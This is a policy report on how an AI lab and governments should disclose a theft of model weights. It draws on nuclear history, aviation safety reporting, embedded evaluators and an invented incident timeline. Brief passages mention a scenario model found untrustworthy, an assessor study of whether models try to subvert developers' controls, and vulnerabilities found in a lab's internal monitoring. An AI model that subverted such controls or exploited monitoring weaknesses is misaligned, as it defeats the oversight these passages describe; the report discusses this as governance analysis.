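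A wrong accusation can also help the real thief. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* points out that greater suspicion of one country after hard-to-trace attacks means less suspicion of others. If Washington blamed China for every theft, Russia or North Korea would have less to fear.

### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In February 2027 of the scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. An AI system monitoring the company's network detects an unusual transfer, and executives tell the White House.

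In the scenario *AI 2027*, the US president responds to China's theft of an OpenBrain model with cyberattacks on China's leading AI project, but they do little damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Later that year, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that a newer model cannot be trusted. The main argument against pausing is that China is only a couple of months behind.

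This is a story, so it cannot show how likely these events are, but it is a useful warning that telling only the government does not prevent escalation. As in the worked example above, the theft uses up the lead that would have given the company time to be careful.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to achieve AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. The prospect of sabotage would deter states from trying.

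It works only if each side knows enough about the other. A state has to see a rival's dash in time to stop it, and the rival has to believe that the threat is real. A theft of weights changes both:

- The thief can test the leader's model directly, so it has a much better idea of how close the leader is to dominance. That could calm it or persuade it to attack.
- The victim can no longer stop the rival by damaging one data centre, because copies of the stolen model may be anywhere.
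- A victim that hides its knowledge of the theft cannot use that knowledge to deter anyone.

The lab's government can address the last problem without a public statement. Once the lab has removed the intruders, its government can privately confront the other government and explain what it will do if the thief deploys the model. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The lab's government could use this channel to send such a message, though the announcement did not specify which incidents it would cover.

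### The Soviet bomb, Klaus Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

The early nuclear race is the best historical test of these ideas because it included a secret theft, a public announcement about a rival, and a decision to build a much more dangerous weapon.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 23 September 1949 | President Truman announces that there has been an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union |
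| 24 January 1950 | The physicist Klaus Fuchs privately confesses to a British investigator that he spied for the Soviet Union |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb to continue |
| 2 February 1950 | British police arrest Fuchs |
| 10 March 1950 | Truman approves preparations to produce hydrogen bombs |

An American weather plane had collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test. Truman announced the explosion partly because officials expected the news to leak, but he did not explain how the United States knew about it. The Soviet news agency replied that the Americans might have noticed construction blasting, and that the Soviet Union had known the secret of the bomb since 1947. Moscow still learned from the announcement that the United States could detect its tests.

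The Soviet test clearly pushed the Americans towards building the hydrogen bomb. Before approving the work, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one too, and they said yes. But those advisers would have known about the test even if Truman had never announced it. The announcement mainly added public pressure, which grew when a senator mentioned the secret hydrogen bomb research on television in November 1949.

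Fuchs's public exposure cannot have caused the January decision, because it came two days later. A few American officials may have heard of his confession earlier, but the case for the bomb had been under discussion since October. The exposure probably influenced the March decision more. Fuchs had worked on early ideas for a hydrogen bomb, so military leaders feared that the Soviet Union had a head start, and they asked for an all-out programme.

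They had good reason to worry but overestimated what Fuchs had given away, since the design he knew about turned out not to work. A government that learns of a theft does not thereby know how much it helped the thief, and if frightened, it will tend to assume the worst. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

The exposure also affected Britain, which had been discussing closer nuclear cooperation with the United States. The talks collapsed after the arrest of a spy whom Britain had cleared, and Britain carried on building its own bomb. If a model's weights were stolen through an ally's data centre, publicity could damage a joint security programme in the same way.

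### The September 2026 advisory

A recent case shows how the US and Chinese governments behave after a public accusation about AI, although it did not involve stolen weights. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of large-scale distillation, or training on American models' answers. In their joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) blame the companies directly but say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

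That wording is a compromise between naming nobody and accusing a state. It lets American labs know whose accounts to look for, while still allowing the Chinese government to deny involvement.

China denied the US accusation of "malicious" distillation. A foreign ministry spokesperson told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry said that American companies distil Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms. It also offered talks in the same statement, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

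Details in a public accusation need careful checking because mistakes make the evidence easier to dismiss. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. This mistake does not disprove the main charge.

The accusation did not stop diplomacy between the United States and China. Less than three weeks later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed on the incident channel and a dialogue about AI risks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the two sides to meet for the dialogue by November.

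This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the two leaders had agreed to hold talks before the advisory came out and Washington had been avoiding a confrontation. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved trade restrictions on DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held them back to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, the administration had still not blacklisted any Chinese model company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). China might react much more strongly to an accusation that its spies had stolen a model, especially if sanctions followed.

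There is little sign that publicity alone deterred the companies. Z.AI's next flagship model was behind schedule in November, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New American limits on access to chips in overseas data centres threatened to delay it further. The labs could have built their defences against distillation after a confidential warning, but those defences would not work against a thief who already had the weights.

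### What secrecy costs if the theft leaks

A government that hides a theft to avoid a race has to keep it secret for a long time. If the chance of a leak is 5% each month, the chance that the theft has leaked is 46% after one year and 71% after two. OpenAI's 2023 intrusion reached the press about 15 months after the company told its staff.

A leak can cause most of the harm that the government feared from disclosure, and some new harm as well:

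- **Panic.** The first reports may be wrong about which model the thief took. Officials who have kept silent will find it harder to convince anyone that the damage is limited.
- **A rushed accusation.** Public anger raises the cost of saying nothing, so the government may name a state before it has enough evidence or any plan for what to do next.
- **Lost trust among allies.** Countries that could have prepared for attacks will ask why nobody warned them. They may then be less willing to share intelligence or join an agreement on AI.
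- **Lost time.** Defenders will have spent those months without knowing that they needed to prepare.

Secrecy can also fail in a less visible way, by keeping the news from everyone except the rival, as happened with Venona.

If a government decides to keep a theft quiet, it should tell its closest allies early and prepare a statement that confirms the theft and identifies the stolen model without naming a state. Google's 2010 statement about the Aurora attacks was nearly as cautious about attribution, mentioning China but not directly accusing its government.

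## Building a confidential reporting system on the aviation model

Staff at a lab may notice a weakness long before a thief uses it. American aviation has collected such warnings for 50 years by promising confidentiality to the people who send them. AI labs could use a similar system for near misses and security weaknesses, although its sources would need more careful disguise because there are so few labs. An active theft still needs a named report and a fast response.

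### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. A controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 miles away, and they took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet at once. The minimum safe altitude there was 3,400 feet. The plane hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

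Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines never heard about it. *Boeing 727-231*, a history of the crash by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that United also spoke to controllers at Dulles, who agreed to clear planes for this approach later, about 30 miles out. United then decided it did not need to pursue the matter with the FAA.

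Better reporting alone might not have prevented the crash. Investigators found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's terms but had not fixed the problem in time.

### How NASA handles a report

The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975, but it achieved little. Pilots had good reason not to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding. Unions and other aviation groups sat on an advisory committee from the start and encouraged their members to use the system.

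NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends it online or by post.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. They are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
3. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever could fix it. NASA cannot order anyone to act.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
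5. NASA removes everything that identifies the reporter, returns the top strip of the form as proof of the report, and destroys the original.
6. The anonymised accounts that analysts select for full analysis go into a public database. NASA also publishes extracts in a monthly newsletter.

One alert in 2023 concerned confusing markings on a taxiway at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge the painted "X" and move it closer to the runway.

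NASA received about 400 reports a month at first. It averaged 11,000 a month in 2025, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet. By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports.

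NASA credits the system with helping to shape several safety measures, including a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments. NASA has an interest in saying so, but it admits that nobody can count the accidents the system prevented. The reports are also not a representative sample, because reporting is voluntary.

### The limits on protection from penalties

The FAA will not fine a reporter or suspend their licence for a violation if all of these are true:

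- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The FAA can still record that a violation took place, and NASA passes reports of crimes to the authorities with names attached. The scheme therefore protects people who make an honest mistake and report it quickly. Any liability relief for AI reports should have similar limits. It should cover an engineer who accidentally left a copy of model weights on an unsecured machine, but not one who sold them.

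### Public investigation and nuclear peer review

After an aviation accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and publishes its findings, naming the airline. The NTSB is independent of the FAA and can criticise it, as it did after TWA 514. In 2025 the NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports and issued 131 new recommendations. After a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the board issued urgent recommendations without waiting for its final report.

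Other countries often do worse. The Flight Safety Foundation found that investigators worldwide had released final reports for only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and about 41% of the fatal ones, according to Airways.

Nuclear power relies partly on confidential peer review. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years. INPO gives its assessment to the operator but does not publish it. Operators also share accounts of equipment failures and other events through INPO. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the nuclear regulator withhold reports that INPO had voluntarily given it.

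Connell adds in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that the nuclear industry has also adopted an approach similar to NASA's for gathering safety information. Plants must still report serious events to the regulator, which publishes most of those notices. Private criticism also has limits. INPO had repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania before 1987, when the regulator shut it down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

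Nuclear operators help one another partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI labs have some of the same incentive, but they compete much more directly for customers and staff. Peer review among labs would therefore need a regulator's backing even more than peer review among nuclear operators did.

### Why a theft is different from a mistake

A public database of labs' security problems would help attackers as well as defenders, because an intruder who reads about a weakness can use it. Aviation warnings about hazards such as mountains don't carry this risk, since sharing them doesn't make the hazard more dangerous.

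After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NASA began to receive more reports about aviation security. According to Connell, who worked at NASA, a study found that these reports were extremely sensitive and needed different methods of analysis. NASA proposed a separate system for them with stronger protections.

During an active theft, the aviation system's wait of up to five working days could also give an intruder time to finish copying a model, and destroying the original report, as that system does, could destroy evidence. Investigators need to know who saw what and be able to call that person back.

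The table below separates the events that suit a confidential reporting system from those that do not.

| What someone at a lab notices | Where to report it |
|---|---|
| Weights on a machine with weak access controls, but no sign that anyone took them | Confidential system |
| An attempted break-in that the lab stopped | Confidential system, and CISA if the traces might help others |
| A flaw in a product that several labs use | Confidential system, which immediately alerts the supplier and the other labs in private |
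| Files leaving the network now | The lab's security team at once, which tells the FBI and CISA |
| A theft that has ended | A named report to CISA and the FBI first, then the lessons to the confidential system |

Some people will choose the wrong channel. The staff of a confidential system should therefore check every report for signs of a theft within an hour or so, and the system's rules should make clear when staff will pass on a reporter's name.

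### How much anonymity five labs can offer

An airline pilot who reports to NASA is one of thousands who do so each month. If five frontier labs used a similar system, a reader would start with a one-in-five chance of guessing which lab a report came from, and every detail in the report would make the lab easier to identify.

Suppose a report mentions a kind of storage fault that is four times as likely at one lab as at each of the others. A reader who saw a 20% chance that the report came from that lab would now put it at 50%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 80%. Details such as a supplier's name, the size of a model or the week of an incident could easily be that revealing.

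The system could also accept reports from 45 cloud providers, data centres and smaller AI companies, so that a reader trying to guess which organisation had the problem would start with 50 candidates instead of five. This helps only when the problem could have happened at any of them. A report about the weights of a frontier model would narrow the candidates to the five frontier labs again.

Employees are even easier for their own managers to identify. If eight engineers can reach the storage system described in a report, the managers start with a one-in-eight chance of guessing who filed it, and they may remember who complained about the system. Removing names will not hide employees, so they need legal protection against retaliation.

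There are several ways to reduce the risk to labs:

- **Publish the lesson without the story.** "Check who can read your backup copies" is useful even if nobody knows which lab failed to check.
- **Publish in batches.** Combining several months of reports makes dates less revealing. Urgent lessons should still go to the other labs immediately and in private.
- **Use a small circle in which members know one another.** The UK Flight Safety Committee began in 1959 with nine members, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*. Airlines discuss incidents there under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

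Sharing reports within a small circle is probably the most realistic choice for frontier labs, and the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement already allows this among its members. But a circle run by the labs has no independent body to notice when a member withholds information. *ASRS*, a NASA paper from about 2002, similarly warned that organisations with their own reporting systems may suppress information that puts them at a competitive disadvantage. United's internal warning in 1974 is an example of how little a closed system helps anyone outside it.

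### Designs for reporting by AI companies

In most of the designs researchers have published for AI incident reporting, the company files the report, whereas in aviation any worker can. Under those designs, an engineer whose managers ignored a weakness would still need somewhere to send a warning.

The designs differ on what counts as an incident. Ortega wants each lab to write a "national security case" before it releases a model, arguing with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. If a lab claims that its safeguards stop novices from getting help with cyberattacks, a theft of the weights weakens the claim, because the thief can remove the safeguards. Unlike under the American state laws, the theft would count even if nobody had yet been harmed. But the lab writes its own case, so an agency would have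 to check that the lab had not worded its claims to avoid having to report incidents.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a list of what labs should report, including cybersecurity incidents, dangerous capabilities and near misses. Governments would receive everything, including details of how labs train their models. Other labs and independent experts would receive only information about risks and safeguards. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information overlap. For instance, a description of what a thief stole might show rivals how the model works.

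They also suggest that a lab should receive reports only if it contributes some. This rule makes sense for routine lessons because it discourages free riding, but it would be dangerous for urgent warnings. If an intruder were moving from one lab to the next, failing to warn a lab that had refused to join would make it easier for the intruder to steal that lab's model.

Kolt and colleagues want reports to go to an agency that can keep secrets, understand the technology, act on what it learns and stay independent. By contrast, NASA, which runs the aviation system, by design has no power to act on reports, which is partly why pilots trust it. A reporting system for AI labs could also separate collecting reports from acting on them, with a research body collecting near misses and CISA and the FBI handling thefts. NASA already runs a similar system for railways and could advise on the design.

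A confidential reporting system does not help if a lab does not report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors inspect labs, including their protection against theft, and carry out extra reviews after serious incidents. The lab's board, and in some cases regulators, would see the full findings, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The paper says that audits able to rule out serious deception by a lab are not yet feasible, so an auditor could still miss a theft that managers were determined to hide.

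*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) recommends a similar split between public summaries and private detail. The information it recommends disclosing includes the approximate number of employees who can use a lab's internal models. An investigator would want that number on the first day after a theft, so a lab should keep it up to date.

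### Outside assessors who work inside the labs

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors would work inside their companies. They could become a channel between confidential government reports and public statements, because they can see private information and publish their own conclusions.

Anthropic acted first, giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the kind of access an employee has, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

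OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months on whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

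METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. These terms are much better than silent editing, though readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see.

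Assessors can also find security weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But the published assignments for Apollo Research and Transluce concern how models behave, and an assessor doing that work would not normally come across evidence of foreign spying.

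Embedded evaluators may also lack independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who pledged that embedded evaluators would "report incidents" and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at the labs, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The last objection is the most serious for a theft, because Anthropic could remove an evaluator for asking about it, while a bank cannot remove a government supervisor for asking about missing money.

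The labs' agreements with assessors should cover theft explicitly. An assessor who learns of a theft should tell the board and, if the lab has not reported it within a day, tell CISA directly. The lab should not be able to block that report, but it should be able to delay publication while an intruder is active. The delay should also apply to any notice that the lab has redacted a passage about security, since the notice could alert the thief.

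### Signs that a reporting system is failing

A confidential system can fail quietly, since outsiders see little of what it does. Its managers and advisers should watch for these signs:

- **Reports dry up.** In 2025 a charter airline safety group saw fewer violations in its members' reports. It warned that employees might simply be reporting less, according to AIN, which noted that NASA's volumes remained high. Managers of an AI system should likewise compare it with other sources. If a lab sends three reports a quarter on average, it will send none by chance in only about 5% of quarters.
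- **Staff can't keep up.** InvestigateWest once reported that NASA fully processed only 20% of its aviation reports, with funding flat since 1997. An AI system would receive far fewer reports, but each could take days to understand.
- **Alerts get no answer.** The system should record who received each alert, what they did and when.
- **The same weakness appears at a second lab.** Either the first warning did not reach that lab or the lab ignored it.
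- **Someone identifies a reporter.** One punished engineer could silence the staff of every lab, so the advisers should investigate each case and tell other users what they have changed.
- **Serious incidents appear elsewhere first.** If a newspaper, an assessor or a court case reveals a near miss that nobody reported, the managers should find out whether staff knew about the system and whether they trusted it.
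- **Redactions grow.** An assessor who can publish conclusions but almost none of the evidence is asking the public for a great deal of trust. If this happens in report after report, a regulator should examine the full versions.

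## A worked case: who is told what, hour by hour

The theft in this section is invented. A publicly traded American lab serves customers in the EU and has signed the EU's code of practice. Its best model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, fills two terabytes. At 9 am on a Monday, an engineer notices that a storage machine sent data to an unfamiliar address over the weekend at 100 megabits a second. The transfer ended at 5 that morning after about 44 hours, the time it would take to send two terabytes at that speed.

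Times are counted from the engineer's discovery. The law is as it stood in early December 2026, when Fischer and Presta found that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report. This lab likewise makes most of its early choices itself.

### Hour 1: an unexplained transfer

The lab knows how much data left, when, and to what address, but not what the data was, because the sender encrypted it. A badly configured backup could explain the transfer.

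The head of security tells the chief executive, the chief lawyer and four engineers, in person or by phone. She also calls the lab's contact at the FBI. She says a model may have left the network over the weekend and an intruder may still be inside, and asks whether the FBI recognises the address. She leaves out what the model can do. If the cause turns out to be a backup, the call will have wasted only ten minutes.

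The EU's five-day deadline is the only one that may have started, since a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger it. The lawyer counts from this hour to be safe.

The engineers will want to block the address and reset passwords. Cyber agencies from five countries advise against both in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), because the intruder can easily switch to a new address and probably has other passwords. The agencies want investigators to copy logs and the contents of memory first, communicate outside the affected network, and avoid looking up the intruder's address from it. They do allow one quiet measure, reducing the privileges of the affected accounts, which the lab uses to cut those accounts off from its other models. CISA (2020) has since archived its notice of this advice as possibly outdated,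 so the lab should ask the FBI whether any of it has changed.

An engineer who noticed on Sunday should still have blocked the transfer, because the thief was taking 45 gigabytes an hour, a little over 2% of the model.

### Hour 24: a probable theft

Overnight, the engineers look for unusual use of file-archiving programs, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists as a sign that someone is preparing data for removal. They find that on Friday night somebody used an administrator's account to split the model into 400 archives with dull names, which no backup does. At hour 20, the head of security writes down that she believes a theft has occurred, and why.

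If CIRCIA's final rule were in force, its 72-hour reporting period would start with that note and end at hour 92. For now, the lab sends CISA a voluntary report covering the machines, dates, account and address. It gives the FBI its logs but waits to describe the model's abilities until they meet in person.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which has demanded immediate notice, gets a short message reporting a probable theft, naming a contact and asking the Force not to publicise the news.

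The lab tells its board by phone and hires outside investigators. Everyone who knows about the theft stops trading the lab's shares. The lab does not yet tell other staff, customers or rival labs.

### Hour 72: a complete copy and a suspected state

By Thursday, the investigators have found that the amount of data sent out matches the size of the archives, so the thief almost certainly has the whole model. The intruder came in through another company's remote-access product, though nobody knows how, and left two hidden ways back in. The FBI tells a cleared executive that a foreign intelligence service has used the same address before.

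The board decides that the theft is material to investors. Under SEC rules, the lab now has four business days to disclose it, until the following Wednesday, day 9. In the same minute, the lawyer emails the FBI a request for delay that she drafted on Tuesday. The Justice Department agrees to delay disclosure by 30 days, until day 39, because the flaw has no fix and the intruder is still inside.

On Thursday, two more groups learn of the intrusion. The maker of the remote-access product gets the technical evidence so that it can find the flaw, but the lab doesn't tell it what the thief took. The other frontier labs get the address, the archive names and the intruder's methods, but the lab doesn't tell them which model it lost or which state the FBI suspects.

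### Day 5: the EU report and the first repairs

The EU report is due on Saturday. The European Commission has published a form for it, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The lab can leave gaps if it records what is missing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The lab reports the dates, the model, the chain of events and its response, and marks the intruder's exact method as unknown. It leaves out the suspected state, which it knows only from a classified briefing.

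The lawyer may worry that the report will be taken as a confession. The code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Since Tuesday, the lab has been using its own copy of the model to search widely used software for flaws. It now reports the worst ones to the software's maintainers, with a deadline for fixing them, but doesn't mention the theft.

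### Day 15: an extension and a restricted warning

On day 12, the investigators find a third way for the intruders to get back in. An independent director therefore extends the lab's self-imposed two weeks of public silence to day 30. The lab also tells the FBI about the discovery because it bears on the reasons for the SEC delay.

California's 15 days would end today, but the lab owes the state no report because nobody has been hurt.

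The first fixes are ready, including one for the remote-access product. CISA sends a warning to named people at hospital groups, banks and power companies. CISA lists the fixes to install by Friday and explains that a capable attacker may soon exploit the flaws, but leaves out the lab's name and the theft.

On day 19, a Saturday, the lab removes the intruder. It closes all three routes, rebuilds the affected machines and resets every password at the same time. If the intruder reached the central login server of a Microsoft network, one reset isn't enough. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the account that signs login tickets stores two passwords, so engineers must change its password twice and let the first change spread through the network before making the second.

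### Day 30: the public statement

The investigators have seen no sign of the intruder for 11 days. The lab could legally wait until day 39, but it no longer has a reason to. It warns the FBI, CISA and the Force on Tuesday, and on Wednesday it files with the SEC and publishes a statement in the same hour.

The statement names the model, confirms that someone has a complete copy, and tells readers which repairs to make first. It doesn't name a state or describe the model's most dangerous abilities. It says the lab is withholding some details and gives a date for the next update. Customers get a separate note on whether the intruder touched their data. The lab should have checked on the first day whether any customer's contract required earlier notice.

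The EU's AI Office gets an update the same day, three days before it is due. Further updates are due by day 58 and day 86.

### Day 90: what remains open

Nobody has linked an attack to the stolen model, but the thief still has it. The lab publishes an account of what failed, what it has changed and when it told each government body. It sends the other labs a fuller technical version. It still withholds whatever would reveal the FBI's source.

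The EU case is still open. If the lab learns that the model has injured someone, California's 15 days will start then.

### The timetable

In the table, "required" marks a legal duty or a condition of a legal delay, "demanded" marks the White House's request, and "advised" marks a recommendation. The EU entries are marked "required" because the lab signed the code.

| Audience | Hour 1 | Hour 24 | Hour 72 | Day 5 | Day 15 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
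|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, then board | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| FBI | Advised | Advised | Required | | Required | Advised | Advised |
| CISA | | Advised | | | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| Super Intelligence Force | | Demanded | | | | Advised | |
| Maker of the flawed product | | | Advised | | | | |
| Other frontier labs | | | Advised | | | | Advised |
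| EU AI Office | | | | Required | | Required | Required, by day 86 |
| Software maintainers | | | | Advised | | | |
| Hospitals, banks, power companies | | | | | Advised | Advised | |
| Customers | | | | | | Advised | |
| Investors and the public | | | | | | Required | Advised |

A lab could not keep to this timetable without preparation. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises organisations to work out their notification duties in advance, write down who does what, and give those people the authority to do it. It also suggests setting criteria for escalating incidents and using contracts to require suppliers to disclose theirs.

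In the first hour, the authority to report matters most. One item in NIST's wider framework, copied in myctrl.tools' *RS.CO-02—Internal and external stakeholders are notified of incidents*, requires management to approve notices to law enforcement. A lab's managers should give that approval beforehand, so that the head of security can call the FBI even if the chief executive is on a plane. For incidents caused by a lab's own agents, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend rehearsing the reporting along with the technical response, and labs should do the same for a theft.

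NIST's general guidance is not written for AI labs. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists as future work an update to that guidance and new resources for model developers.

### If one fact changes

**If the thief took only research secrets,** the lab can skip the warnings to software maintainers, hospitals and banks, because they have no stolen model to defend against. It should still tell the FBI, CISA and the other labs in the same order as before. The EU deadline may not apply, but a lab that decides not to report should record its reasons. The lab still has to tell investors if the loss is material. If the secrets include an unpublished method of breaking encryption, the order changes, and the lab should call the NSA within the hour and then tell the maintainers of the affected encryption software before it tells rival labs.

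**Suppose the thief is a criminal group** that demands $50 million on Tuesday. Keeping the theft secret now does much less good, and the group could sell the model to many buyers. The warning to hospitals and banks should move from day 15 to day 2 or 3, even though few fixes will be ready. The public statement should follow within a week, unless the FBI is about to make an arrest or seize the server. The lab should also disconnect a set of backups before it does anything the intruder can see, because a cornered intruder may set off ransomware. If the lab pays, it gets only a promise to delete a file that the group may already have copied.

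**An agency brought the news.** The FBI calls on Monday and identifies the storage machine and the weekend of the incident. Once the security contact has verified the caller, the lab first informs its chief executive and an engineer who can examine the machine. The lawyer should count the EU deadline from the FBI's call, because the lab knows that this machine held weights. The lab itself still reports to CISA and the Force, since the FBI may not have told them. It can send other labs the traces it found in its own logs, but it needs the FBI's permission to share anything else.

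**A journalist has the story.** On day 10, a reporter calls at 10 am and plans to publish at 6 pm. The lab tells the FBI first, then tries to remove the intruder earlier than planned. It has found only two of the intruder's three ways back in, so the intruder would probably keep access through the third. The lab should keep searching and not announce that its network is clean. That afternoon, it calls CISA, the EU's AI Office, software maintainers, and the most exposed hospitals and banks. It submits the SEC filing and releases the public statement before 6 pm. The lab can ask the reporter not to identify the unfixed product, but it should not deny the theft.

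**An agency asks for silence.** On day 28, the FBI asks the lab to delay its public statement because agents are watching the server where the thief keeps the model. The lab should delay only that statement and the note to customers. The EU update and any further warnings to defenders go ahead, in wording the lab has agreed with the FBI. The lab should get the request in writing, with an end date. The SEC delay lets the lab hold the statement until day 39 at the latest, and any request to extend that delay must arrive by day 32. If the FBI also wants to stop the warnings to hospitals, the lab should refuse unless a senior official accepts responsibility in writing for leaving them unprepared.

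### Failures a reviewer could find

A reviewer can check most of this afterwards by comparing the times of calls, emails and decisions. One late call may be an honest mistake, but a late call with no notes to explain it is harder to excuse. The reviewer should look for:

- a delay with no end date, or an extension that repeats the original reasons;
- no record of when the lab came to believe that a theft had occurred, or a recorded time much later than the engineers' own messages suggest;
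- a call to a public relations firm before the first call to the FBI;
- blocked addresses or new passwords before anyone had copied the evidence, unless the lab was stopping a transfer;
- discussion of the intrusion on the company's own email or Slack;
- a request to delay the SEC filing that came after the decision that the theft was material;
- share sales by anyone who knew;
- advertisements for the lab's security during the silence;
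- warnings that gave recipients nothing to do, or that nobody followed up;
- an agency file that doesn't name the official who decided whom to warn;
- no meeting to learn from the incident, which NIST recommends as recovery ends, or the same weakness still open on day 90.
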